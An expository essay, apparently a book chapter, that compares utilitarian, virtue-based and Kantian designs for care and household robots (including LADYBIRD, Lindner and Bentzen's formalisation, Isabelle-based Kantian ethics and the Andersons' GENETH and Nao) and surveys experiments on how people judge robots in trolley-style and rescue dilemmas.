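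This procedure can also reward a selfish ranking. If Bob had ranked small children at 1 and Alice had interrupted while the robot was serving him, he would have kept the robot. Reichert and colleagues reply that a user's ranks apply to everyone, so nobody can ask for special treatment by name. But Bob can give high ranks to the reasons that usually apply to him. The robot can check some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass when someone says he is about to miss a flight, but it can't check whether Bob's moral opinions are sincere.

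The owner of a home robot could use its settings to specify what is good or bad for himself, or to specify how much other people count. If Mr Smith says that worrying about Jonas would hurt him much more than the designer guessed, he is giving a utilitarian robot information it needs. If he gave his neighbours' well-being zero weight, Jonas would still maximise a total but would no longer be utilitarian.

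A robot that maximises a sum is not necessarily utilitarian, because the right numbers can make it behave in almost any way. If Harriet set the penalty for each lie Robbie told at a million units, Robbie would hardly ever lie, much like a robot with a deontological design. The two would differ only in unusual cases. If one lie today would save Robbie from having to tell two tomorrow, Robbie would lie today, but a robot with a strict rule against lying would not.

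### Settings with limits

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated robot whose settings have less influence on its choices. The robot reminds an elderly resident to take his medicine, and he says he will but doesn't. It can remind him again, record the missed dose for a care worker to read later, or alert the care worker immediately. It scores each option for the resident's well-being and autonomy. For example, obeying him scores 1 for autonomy, and alerting the care worker scores −0.7.

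The robot follows fixed rules by default, rather than always choosing the option with the highest total. It breaks a rule only if stored judgements from an experienced elder-care practitioner support doing so and the scores pass thresholds set by the robot's "character". A care home chooses the character by deciding how strongly the robot should favour autonomy and well-being and how much risk it may take. Ramanayake and Nallur regard this as closer to virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character behind them, than to utilitarianism.

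Four robot characters were tested in six cases. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had not missed a dose before, the character that favoured autonomy and accepted risk reminded him twice more, then only recorded the missed dose. The character that favoured well-being alerted the care worker after he broke his word twice. With insulin, where a missed dose can be fatal, all four characters alerted the care worker the first time.

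Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5. Nearly all the ratings were 3 or higher, and the only 2 went to a robot that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller. One ethicist expected the robots that strongly favoured autonomy to respect the resident's choice, even against the practitioner's judgement, when the resident had already missed two doses of a medicine such as a blood pressure pill. The practitioner's judgement protects residents from a badly chosen setting, but it can also overrule one that a resident would have chosen carefully. If Mr Smith needed insulin and would rather risk missing a dose than have Jonas report him, none of the four characters would let him.

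## Robots programmed to check duties

A resident who wants to keep his missed doses private might do better with a robot that has an absolute rule against reporting them. Jonas would only have to recognise that a message to the nurse breaks the rule, and not send it. It would not have to score Mr Smith's autonomy or estimate the harm of going without a pill. Some programs of this kind check a list of acts, others apply one of Kant's tests, and one weighs duties in a way it learned from ethicists. Somebody still has to describe the situation to the program, and that description often determines the answer.

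### Filtering plans with a list of rules

The simplest deontological program takes every plan the robot could carry out and removes the ones that break a rule. If F is the set of forbidden acts and R is the set of acts required in the present situation, then

plan *p* passes if *p* contains no act in F and every act in R

A ban on lying removes every plan in which Jonas tells the junkyard story, even one that would do the most good. The robot then chooses among the remaining plans by some other standard, such as speed. Makers can write such rules in plain language for robots that run on language models, but a small hand-built example is easier to follow.

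Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, designed a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. An ordinary one sucks up beetles and spiders along with the crumbs, and many people think it wrong to kill harmless animals. The decision tree comes down to three questions:

1. Is something in the way? If not, keep vacuuming.
2. Is it an animal? If not, go on to any checks for objects.
3. Is the animal small enough to be sucked in? If so, stop, and tell the owner if necessary. If not, carry on, because the machine can't swallow a cat.

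A robot following the tree never weighs harm to a ladybird against a clean floor. Bendel attaches numbered notes to the tree's questions, giving moral reasons as well as reasons of cost and safe operation, and suggests printing the notes in the manual. Before paying for the machine, a buyer could then read why it stops.

Recognising the ladybird is the difficult part. Bendel would combine colour sensors, software that measures the spots, and image recognition that examines the whole insect, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Recognition errors, rather than faults in the rule, could make the robot stop needlessly for pizza or kill a ladybird it mistakes for a crumb.

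Bendel would also let customers choose their own rules, so someone who hates spiders could buy a machine that sucks them up. He argues that in many household situations only the residents' morality counts. That is reasonable for spiders, though he admits that the exception contradicts the animal-friendly approach. But letting Harriet choose the rules would be a bad way to protect her visitors from her.

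To make such a filter Kantian, the programmer would have to either apply Kant's tests herself and enter the results, or write software that applies them.

### The humanity formula as a causal model

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, wrote software for the humanity formula. To use it, a programmer lists the actions available, the background facts, the possible consequences and the people involved. She adds equations for what causes what, such as

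lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken

which means that the light goes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb isn't broken. She also lists the goals of each action, and marks which actions and consequences are good (+) or bad (−) for each person. An action or consequence affects a person if it carries either mark. One event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

The test then needs three definitions:

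End(*p*): at least one goal of the action is good for *p*, and no goal is bad for *p*

Means(*p*): the action, or something it causes, affects *p* and causes one of the goals

Permitted: for every person *p*, if Means(*p*) then End(*p*)

In one of Kant's own examples, Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends to keep it forever. He uses her to get the money, and his goal is bad for her, so the program forbids the loan. It would also forbid a night robot from sedating the shouting woman if its only goal was to let her neighbours sleep, because the sedative would affect her and bring about a goal that does nothing for her.

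The program can forbid an act that leaves everyone better off. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, the program forbids the gift because he uses Alice as a means and has no goal that benefits her. If the programmer adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the program permits the gift. A utilitarian would judge both cases the same because the results are identical.

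Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader definition of a means, which covers everyone affected by any direct consequence of the action. The two definitions give different answers to the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. The program permits the diversion under the narrower definition, because the one person's death doesn't help save the five. It forbids the diversion under the broader definition, because that person is affected and no goal benefits them. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of definition to whoever builds the model.

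### Why the lie to Mr Smith passes

Jonas's lie is easy to enter in this form:

believes := lie

exercises := believes

Goal of the lie: exercises

Effects on Mr Smith: believes (−), exercises (+)

The lie uses Mr Smith as a means, because the false belief affects him and gets him to exercise. It also treats him as an end, because its only goal is good for him. The program therefore permits the lie under either definition of a means.

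The Kantian objection to the lie was that Mr Smith cannot agree to it, but the model does not represent agreement. Lindner and Bentzen use the example of Bob, who has a leg amputated to save his life. The program permits the operation because, although it harms him, its goal benefits him. It would permit the operation for the same reason if the surgeon acted against Bob's will.

Because Mr Smith's false belief is bad for him, the programmer could block Jonas's lie by listing that belief as a second goal. But she would then be deciding for herself whether the belief is a goal or only a step towards one. The program also forbids suicide, on the assumption that people cannot benefit from their own deaths. If she thought release from severe pain was a benefit and listed it as the goal, the program would permit suicide. Her entry would therefore determine how a robot responded to an old man who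 asked for help preparing to end his life.

The definitions also leave out the duty to help. If Bob walks past while Alice is drowning, the program permits it because he isn't using her. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle that the agent should choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then rescue her. But Jonas's lie and honest encouragement both aim to benefit one person, and the agent may choose freely or at random when actions tie, so Jonas could toss a coin to decide whether to lie. The principle also takes account of how many people benefit but not how much, so Robbie would have to abandon Harriet's dinner whenever it could do two strangers a small favour.

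Lindner and Bentzen say they were not trying to find the correct interpretation of Kant, and they acknowledge that their program cannot handle his example of a man who wastes his talents. The program also does not account for consent, which is a more serious problem for a care robot. It is good at detecting when a robot exploits a patient for someone else's benefit, but a care robot will probably have reason to deceive patients mostly for their own good.

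### The universal law test in a theorem prover

*Automated Kantian Ethics* puts the universal law test into Isabelle, software that checks logical proofs and can find many of them automatically. It encodes a maxim as three parts,

(C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G

In Jonas's maxim, C is that a patient refuses to exercise, A is telling him falsely that his robot will go to the junkyard, and G is that he exercises. Someone wills a maxim if they do A whenever C holds. The maxim is effective if G comes about exactly when they will it. The program adds Kant's test to an existing logic of obligation as one new axiom:

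if M would not be effective when everyone wills M, then M is prohibited

The program uses the practical interpretation of a contradiction. The logical interpretation would not rule out a mother's maxim of killing her crying child to get some sleep, since killing stays possible however many people do it. The practical interpretation rules it out because if every mother followed it, her own mother might have killed her, so she could not be secure in her own life.

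The axiom is inconsistent unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already include the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast."

The program defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly saying something false and whose goal requires somebody to believe it. A person supplies the assumption that if everyone says a certain thing falsely, nobody believes it. Isabelle then proves that lying is wrong. Joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. The same reasoning would permit Robbie's "I missed you" as a mere greeting. With further assumptions, the program reproduces Korsgaard's argument for lying to the murderer at the door.

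Mr Smith's case is simpler. Jonas can achieve his goal only if Mr Smith believes the story, so the proof about lying applies and the lie is prohibited. Two programs, each based on one of Kant's tests, therefore give different answers on whether Jonas may lie. A cautious manufacturer could run both and prohibit any action that fails either test.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* also checks the program against eight properties that a Kantian system should have, such as the ability to prohibit both violence and broken promises. The program has all eight, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy has two and the underlying logic alone has none. This is good evidence that the new axiom does what its designer intended, though the designer also chose the properties.

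### What a person still has to supply

The prover needs a maxim in logical notation, definitions of terms such as "lie", and facts about how people behave. To use it in a robot, engineers would have to add software that turns a real situation into a maxim and the prover's verdict into an action. *Automated Kantian Ethics* leaves both steps to future work and says the system isn't ready for deployment.

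Choosing the maxim is the hardest of these tasks. Suppose a man's maxim is to marry a man because he is a man. If all men did this, the argument goes, sexual reproduction would stop, so the maxim seems to fail. Kantians reply that his maxim is really to marry the man he loves, which passes. A program would need to know why people marry to pick the better description.

The facts given to the prover can also be wrong for a particular patient. The usual assumption about trust does not hold for the widower with dementia, because he forgets each lie he hears. If a programmer includes it anyway, the prover will prohibit the comforting lie about his wife. If the programmer leaves it out, that proof against the lie fails, and the programmer's opinion of his memory will have decided a moral question.

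Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, deals with part of the description problem by leaving circumstances out of the maxim, so that it contains only an act and a purpose. Olson's logic also replaces names with variables. "Jonas will lie to Mr Smith so that he exercises" becomes a law that covers every carer and patient, so Jonas can't pass the test by choosing a maxim that only it could follow. But without circumstances, the logic cannot represent the condition that a lie is told only when the listener is a murderer, and can distinguish such a lie from Jonas's only by its purpose.

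To test a maxim, the program assumes that the agent wills the universal law and also wills to act on the maxim in the resulting world, then checks for a contradiction. Olson works through three examples: making a false promise to get travel money, murdering a rival for a job, and never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. Nobody could survive without ever being helped, and willing requires being alive, so never helping contradicts a requirement of willing. In this logic, that kind of contradiction gives an imperfect duty, while a contradiction with the maxim's own purpose gives a perfect duty. This is an advance on *Automated Kantian Ethics*, which doesn't separate the two. But if willing requires being alive, Jonas can't will anything, so a robot would have to test its maxim as though a person held it.

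The false promise example shows how much a proof can depend on its factual assumptions. Olson's proof assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever breaks one. On that assumption, a single false promise would destroy all trust, so the liar's promise creates the contradiction by itself and the universal law adds nothing. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional breaches, a difficulty Powers raised in 2006, and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few" to the logic. For now, the logic cannot express the fact that patients trust nurses even though a few nurses lie.

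### Duties learned from ethicists

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson use prima facie duties, in the tradition of Ross, rather than universal laws. They try to learn from particular cases which duty should take priority when duties conflict. They expect ethicists to agree about many of the limited situations a robot will meet, even without agreeing about ethics in general. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, they say machines should not decide for themselves where ethicists disagree.

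Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, describe software that learns a rule from an ethicist's answers. In their main example, a patient refuses his medicine, and the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The ethicist enters a case and identifies the better action and the features that matter. The software infers a duty from each feature and scores both actions on it, positively if the action satisfies the duty and negatively if it violates it.

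If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the software prompts the ethicist to explain the difference. For example, the ethicist thought the robot should keep quiet when the medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but should notify someone when it would remove debilitating symptoms. Both cases had a benefit score of 1, so the ethicist raised the score in the more serious case to 2. When a later patient wouldn't respond to the robot, the ethicist added a duty to maintain interaction.

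To compare the actions, the software subtracts the score for keeping quiet from the score for notifying. The final rule makes notifying preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the difference for preventing harm is 1 or more
- the difference for interaction is 1 or more
- the difference for benefit is 3 or more
- the differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit, −1 for autonomy and −1 for interaction

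Suppose Mr Smith refuses a pill that would ease some mild stiffness.

| Duty | Notify | Keep quiet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provide benefit | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Maintain interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benefit difference is below 3, and the autonomy difference is too low for the last condition. None of the conditions holds, so Jonas does not notify the doctor. If the pill would relieve severe pain, the benefit scores would be 2 and −2, the difference would be 4, and Jonas would notify the doctor. It would also notify the doctor if missing the pill would harm him, because the harm difference would be 2.

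In a separate check on the software, ethicists agreed with its judgement on 123 of 140 questions. That is encouraging, but a care robot that chose wrongly in one case out of eight would soon frustrate its users.

### Why the result is neither Kantian nor utilitarian

Anderson and Anderson describe preventing harm and providing benefit as utilitarian duties and respect for autonomy as a deontological one. A Kantian would object that the other two duties can outweigh autonomy. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, yet the robot challenges his decision whenever the expected harm is great enough. The justification for its choices also comes from ethicists' intuitions about cases, not from either of Kant's tests.

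A utilitarian would object that the rule considers only the patient, and that it counts his autonomy even when respecting it makes nobody happier. Nor does it simply add up the scores. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give a later robot six possible actions and seven duties, including one to stay ready for work by charging its battery. In their example, three of the duties score zero for every action. These are the other four, with the totals added:

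| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A robot that added the scores would find charging, reminding the patient and looking for something to do tied. Under the Andersons' principle, the robot reminds the patient.

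### Wrong descriptions

Each of these programs can fail if it has the wrong description of what the robot is doing. The vacuum cleaner's errors are the easiest to find, because its maker can test it on thousands of photographs of ladybirds and pizza. There is no similar test set for maxims. Olson's example is a murder described as destroying a collection of cells, a true description that might pass the test for maxims. Jonas's programmer could likewise enter the junkyard story as "motivating a patient".

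Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* suggests giving care robots adaptive simulations of the real world so they can better predict what patients need, for example when someone stops responding in an emergency. A good simulation could supply the causes and effects in Lindner and Bentzen's model, but it would not show whether Mr Smith's false belief was a goal or a side effect.

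The Andersons' robot also needs descriptions, but most of them are medical. A doctor can judge how much harm a missed dose would do far more easily than which of several maxims belongs to a robot, so their design is the most practical of the four for a care home. The scores and the rule still depend on moral judgements, but ethicists make most of these before the robot arrives.

### Conflicting rules

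If the robot Jonas has promised Mr Smith to keep quiet about his missed pills and promised Mr Smith's daughter to report them, a filter that forbids breaking promises rules out both plans and leaves Jonas with no permitted action. The programmer can prevent this by ranking the rules, as Isaac Asimov did in his laws of robotics, which put obeying people before self-protection. But a fixed ranking can be badly wrong. In Asimov's story *The Bicentennial Man*, bullies order a robot to take itself apart. It has to obey, and it can't defend itself without harming them.

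Among other properties, *Automated Kantian Ethics* checks that obligations never contradict each other, but this doesn't determine which promise Jonas should break. Somebody would have to work that out and enter the result.

The Andersons designed their software for conflicts between duties, and it handles them better, but its rule can still rank each of two actions above the other. Suppose that reporting a missed pill would prevent harm but make Mr Smith stop talking to the robot. The rule prefers reporting to keeping quiet because reporting does better on harm, but it also prefers keeping quiet to reporting because keeping quiet does better on interaction. The Andersons say that verdicts on untested cases are provisional, and an ethicist could correct this one by entering it as a new case.

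### Cases the rules don't cover

A filter blocks only the actions on its list. Bendel's vacuum cleaner would stop for a ladybird but suck up an earring unless somebody had added a check for jewellery. The maker could instead forbid everything not on an approved list, but the machine would then stop at any object missing from the list, including harmless ones such as socks.

The same problem is more worrying in Olson's logic, because it permits a maxim if the program finds no contradiction, and a program with fewer facts can find fewer contradictions. A robot without the information that promises depend on trust would classify a false promise as permissible. It would be safer for the robot to ask a person whenever it lacked facts about an act, but it would first have to detect that they were missing.

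The Andersons' medication rule contains no duty of honesty. If a programmer used it to decide whether Jonas should tell the junkyard lie, and scored the exercise as a considerable benefit, the benefit difference would be 4 and Jonas would lie. An ethicist who disapproved could enter the lie as a case. The software would detect that this case had the same scores as a justified report to the doctor but the opposite verdict, and would prompt her for the missing feature. She could then add honesty. This is an advantage over a fixed list of duties, but it prevents the lie only if someone anticipates it before Jonas tells it.

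### Tests on physical robots

The Andersons have taken their design furthest. They programmed an earlier version of the medication rule, with duties of benefit, harm and autonomy, into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao can find a patient, bring him medicine, talk to him and email the overseer. The overseer first enters when the medicine is due, the most harm and benefit at stake, and how long each would take to develop or disappear. The robot recalculates its scores as time passes, so it may accept a refusal at nine o'clock and send an email at noon. According to Scientific American, Nao was, to the Andersons' knowledge, the first robot to rely on an ethical principle. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later ran their approach on both a simulated and a real robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*.

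The Kantian programs have not reached that stage in the papers that introduced them. Lindner and Bentzen demonstrate theirs as a Python library, *Automated Kantian Ethics* runs on maxims that a person has written out for Isabelle, and Olson presents written proofs. Bendel's vacuum cleaner was still a design in 2017, and students were due to build a prototype. Nao made its own decisions, but its programmers let it choose only among a few actions, such as reminding the patient again, accepting his refusal or notifying the overseer, and lying to him was not one of them.

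## Experiments on robots in life-and-death dilemmas

Nao's programmers gave it only mild actions to choose from, but psychologists have mostly asked people about robots that must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In these sacrificial dilemmas, a robot that tries to save the most lives acts differently from one with an absolute rule against killing, so people's reactions should give some idea of which design they prefer. Most of the studies are vignette experiments, in which participants read short stories that differ in one respect, such as whether a human or a robot makes the decision.

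People expect utilitarian choices from robots more than from humans, but they often trust an adviser less for recommending that someone kill one person for the greater good. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies asked different questions.

### Expecting, permitting, blaming and trusting

People who "expect" a robot to sacrifice one person may be predicting that it will or judging that it should. Permitting the sacrifice is a weaker judgment than thinking the robot should make it, because a person can think an action is allowed without thinking it is required. Blame concerns a choice the robot has already made, and people may blame an agent less for a choice they think was wrong if the decision was hard. Trust concerns what the robot will do next, including in situations the story doesn't mention.

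People sometimes give different answers when asked whether an act is permissible and whether someone should do it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 US adults both questions about an agent who could divert a runaway train towards one man to save four. About one in eight gave answers that didn't match. Forty-three people thought the diversion permissible but said the agent should not do it. Another 89 thought it impermissible but said the agent should do it, perhaps because they regarded it as the lesser of two wrongs.

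### The runaway mine train

The train story comes from a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues with 316 participants. Four miners are in a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. An "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", or in other versions a human repairman, can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. More participants thought the robot should switch the train than thought the repairman should, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for not switching it.

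Later papers describe the blame result differently. In the 2016 follow-up *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz say that people blamed humans more for acting and robots more for doing nothing. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) say in *Innocence over utilitarianism* that people in the 2015 experiment blamed the repairman more for the sacrifice but blamed the robot about equally for either choice. In both accounts, people were more willing to excuse a human than a robot for letting the four die.

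The follow-up tested whether the robot's appearance mattered. In the first of its three studies, 633 online participants read the mine story beside a drawing of a man, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. Across the studies, people blamed the mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but they didn't judge the humanoid this way. Malle and Scheutz also report that the difference between judgments of humans and robots can disappear when the story's wording emphasises the victim, for example by saying that the robot directs the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail. A manufacturer could hardly base a design on a preference that depends on a drawing or a phrase, especially if, like 1X, it sells humanoids.

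Chen and Xie ran the mine case again in August 2025. This time, 71.1% of participants thought the diversion permissible for the repairman, and the same share thought it permissible for the robot. Slightly more said that the robot should divert the train (78.7%) than that the repairman should (73.1%), but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. People were stricter when the story mentioned the engineers who had programmed the robot. Chen and Xie didn't ask about blame, so their results don't contradict the earlier blame result. They also described the choice as directing the train toward the single miner, which is close to the wording that had removed the difference before.

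Other evidence is mixed. Sundvall and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Komatsu and colleagues in which both Japanese and American participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for doing nothing. But PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports an experiment in which people found an AI's action in the trolley dilemma less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's. The 2015 result is best treated as an early finding that later studies have only partly repeated.

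Even if the finding were secure, it would not show that people want utilitarian robots. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian program also permits throwing the switch under its narrower definition of a means, so a participant who wants the robot to do this could be a utilitarian or a Kantian who accepts that definition.

The story also makes doing nothing the only way to obey a rule against killing. People can easily understand a repairman who freezes, but a robot that stands beside the switch while four people die may just look useless. They may have blamed the robot for standing still rather than for following a rule.

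### Rescues with no option to do nothing

Sundvall and colleagues avoided this problem with a story in which either choice is a rescue. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water, and the fisherman drifts away from the other two. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the pair who caused the accident, and saving the pair would save more lives. The paper reports seven controlled experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, and one web survey.

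In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale of moral approval. They rated the robot's decision about one point higher when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and could have been due to chance. People therefore objected to the utilitarian choice mainly when a robot made it, which is the reverse of what the mine experiment suggested.

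Two experiments at a Helsinki library, with 186 and 266 participants, varied the robot's body and mind. When the researchers described a floating drone as merely following its programming and an android as able to think for itself, people judged the android most harshly for saving the guilty pair. When the researchers swapped the two descriptions, people disapproved of both robots for saving the pair. A human-like body and a human-like mind each seem to raise the standard people apply, though this is hard to reconcile with the mine study, in which people judged the humanoid more like a man. Another experiment, with 446 English speakers, reduced the motorboaters to one and varied his apparent wealth. People strongly preferred saving the fisherman in either case, with no clear difference between robots and humans.

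The web survey ran on the site of Finland's public broadcaster. About 19,000 visitors rated how acceptable each rescue would be if a robot carried it out, first when the motorboaters were drunk and then when a motor fault caused the crash.

| Cause of the crash | Whom the robot saves | Average rating (1–7) | Share giving the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk motorboaters | One innocent fisherman | 6.32 | 72.5% |
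| Drunk motorboaters | Two guilty motorboaters | 2.94 | 12.8% |
| Motor fault | One innocent fisherman | 4.93 | 36.5% |
| Motor fault | Two innocent motorboaters | 5.10 | 38.6% |

When nobody was to blame, respondents slightly preferred the opposite choice. The survey was open to anyone, all respondents saw the drunk version first, and none rated a human lifeguard. They were also rating what was acceptable, so a high score for saving one person doesn't mean they thought the robot should do so.

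The later experiments were better controlled. Sundvall and colleagues varied whether the fisherman or the motorboaters had been drunk, first with 912 participants, most of them British, and then with 811 Czechs. Participants again found saving the innocent much more acceptable than saving the guilty. Their ratings of robot and human lifeguards differed most when the lifeguard saved one drunk fisherman and left two innocent people to drown. They rated that choice about 0.7 points less acceptable from an android than from a human.

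In the last experiment, with 915 participants, the people in the water were either all drunk or all sober. Participants now preferred saving two people over saving one, whether the lifeguard was a human or an android. They rated the android about half a point lower than the human for saving only one person, but rated both about the same for saving two. So people do care about the number saved, as a utilitarian would, when nobody in the water is more to blame than anyone else.

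Neither design in its simplest form would satisfy these participants. A robot that counts lives would save the drunk pair, and one with a plain duty to rescue would have no reason to consider who was drunk. A programmer could add a rule that favours the innocent, but the robot would then have to judge guilt within seconds, and it could wrongly blame a man who was steering badly because of a stroke.

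Sundvall and colleagues combined their experiments and found that people judged robots clearly more harshly than humans for saving the guilty, but not for saving the innocent. A robot seems to lose more approval than a human would for a choice people consider wrong, and it gains no extra approval for the right one. This gives manufacturers some reason to design robots that avoid unpopular choices, even those people would tolerate from a human carer.

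A robot might have one dose of a drug and two patients, one of whom is slightly more likely to recover with it. A utilitarian would give it to that patient, while someone who cared more about fairness might toss a coin. Kneer and Viehoff studied choices between fairness and total welfare in 2025. According to Chen and Xie, they found that people more often wanted AI to choose fairness than they wanted humans to. This is further evidence that people do not generally want utilitarian machines. One possible reason for the difference is that people value impartiality in a machine, which a coin toss shows most clearly.

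### Advisers who recommend a sacrifice

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) examined trust. Across four studies, 2,604 people in Britain read a dilemma and then a recommendation from a human or an AI adviser. The adviser only made a recommendation, so nobody could blame it for failing to act.

The first study, with 1,008 participants, used two kinds of dilemma. In one, the death is a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one person. In the other, the victim's death is the means of saving the rest. For example, people hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar will die unless someone smothers a crying baby. The utilitarian adviser appealed to the greater good, and the other adviser said that killing is just wrong.

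Participants themselves favoured the sacrifice by 70% to 18% in the side-effect cases, but were almost evenly split when the death was a means, with 42% for and 46% against. They also trusted utilitarian advisers more in the side-effect cases and less in the others. That fits two earlier studies that Myers and Everett or Sundvall and colleagues describe. Starr and colleagues found in 2021 that people considered a robot adviser more trustworthy when it recommended the utilitarian option in a version of the trolley dilemma. Young and Monroe found in 2019 that people trusted utilitarian decision-makers more in a similar case about a self-driving car.

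People trust an adviser more when they agree with the advice. After allowing for this, Myers and Everett found that participants still put slightly more trust in the adviser who refused to kill, in both kinds of case. Participants also trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. Even when they agreed with the AI, they expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human, as if they thought it had given good advice by chance.

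The second study, with 1,030 participants, kept the cases of killing as a means and added two about loyalty. In one, an engineer must choose between a week of building houses for charity and a week with her lonely mother, who is stuck at home after an operation. In the other, a man can give his savings to prevent malaria abroad or to help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Only 22% favoured the utilitarian choice in these cases, and people had less trust in advisers who recommended it. This distrust disappeared once the researchers controlled for disagreement with the advice, but distrust of advisers who recommended killing remained, and it was stronger towards humans than towards AI.

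People in the second study were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice and when a human gave utilitarian advice. The last study, with 377 participants, tested these expectations another way and did not label the advisers as human or AI. In its dilemma, an armed man offers to call off an explosion if an employee kills a colleague chosen at random. Four advisers judged the original case, a version with a woman making the decision, and a version with far more lives at stake.

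| Adviser | Kill one to save 5? | Same choice, made by a woman | Kill one to save 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never utilitarian | No | No | No |
| Changes with the number saved | No | No | Yes |
| Changes with an irrelevant detail | No | Yes | No |

Participants learned only afterwards that at least one adviser was an AI. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the always-utilitarian adviser as the most likely to be an AI. They most trusted the adviser that never recommended killing, and least trusted the one that changed its advice with the employee's sex.

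The adviser that would break its rule to save a thousand lives also earned less trust than the one that never would. An earlier study with 189 participants had found the same for an adviser that would smother the baby to save a hundred people but not five. This is a difficulty for designs based on prima facie duties, because such a robot should override a duty when enough is at stake. Many philosophers would think such an adviser wiser than one with an absolute rule, but people may find its behavior harder to predict.

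### Why people distrust what they expect

People can predict a choice without approving of it, as when a man is sure that his insurer will reject his claim and dislikes the insurer for it. When Myers and Everett's participants guessed that the utilitarian adviser was the AI, they were reporting what they thought machines were like. That belief may be one reason people don't want machines to make moral decisions.

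The mine experiment is harder to explain in this way, because it asked what the robot should do. But it mainly compared a robot with a human, whereas the finding about trust mostly compares utilitarian advisers with other advisers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of people think a man should push someone off a bridge to save five others, and 45% think a robot should. More people would then want the sacrifice from a robot than from a human, but most would still oppose it in both cases. Chen and Xie mention a 2023 study by Chu and Liu that found a similar pattern. When saving others required using the victim as an instrument, more people thought a robot should do it than thought a human should.

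The kind of dilemma matters too. The mine train kills its victim as a side effect, and in cases like that Myers and Everett's participants also tended to favour the sacrifice and to trust the advisers who recommended it. Their distrust of such advisers was clearest when the victim's death was the means of saving the others, which is what the humanity formula forbids. These reactions fit a design that never uses a person merely as a means better than one that only counts lives. They are not enough to call the participants Kantians, since the participants read one-sentence reasons about killing and the greater good, and nothing about maxims.

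One recommendation can also affect whether people trust an adviser in other cases. Someone who learns that it would smother a baby for the greater good may wonder what else it would recommend, and for whom. Myers and Everett discuss earlier research on human decision-makers in which utilitarians seemed less predictable, and in which the difference in how people judged them disappeared once they seemed more predictable. This suggests that a manufacturer could increase trust in a utilitarian robot by making its choices easier to predict. But in the study of the armed man, people trusted the always-utilitarian adviser less than the one that never recommended killing, even though the utilitarian adviser was perfectly consistent.

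AI advisers lost some trust because they were AI, and both AI and human advisers lost some for recommending that someone kill as a means to an end, but these results don't show that people distrust utilitarian advice more when it comes from a machine. In the second study, that advice reduced trust in AI advisers less than in human ones, perhaps because people expected no better from AI. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI might therefore be useful for raising an option that a human adviser would be embarrassed to mention.

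### From the mine to the living room

The mine case gives little evidence about paternalism, because one man dies to benefit four others, whereas Jonas's lie would deceive and help the same man. Someone could accept a robot killing one miner to save four and still deny that Jonas may trick Mr Smith for his own good. The closest household match to the mine case is the night robot that could sedate a shouting woman, because her silence would be the means to her neighbours' sleep. Going by the crying-baby case, a robot that recommended sedating her would probably lose some people's trust, but it is less clear how much, since neither the sedative nor a lost night's sleep would kill anyone.

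The stories also make the consequences certain. Participants know that the four miners will die if the train stays on course, whereas Jonas can only guess whether Mr Smith will believe it and, if so, whether he will exercise. People might accept a utilitarian choice from a robot that is always right about the results, but reject it from one that estimates them from a questionnaire and a wristband.

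Participants judge the repair robot as spectators who do not have to live with it. As with driverless cars, they might approve of a utilitarian design but not want one for themselves. Mr Smith is Jonas's passenger and would be its victim if it lied, so his answer could differ from that of someone reading about him.

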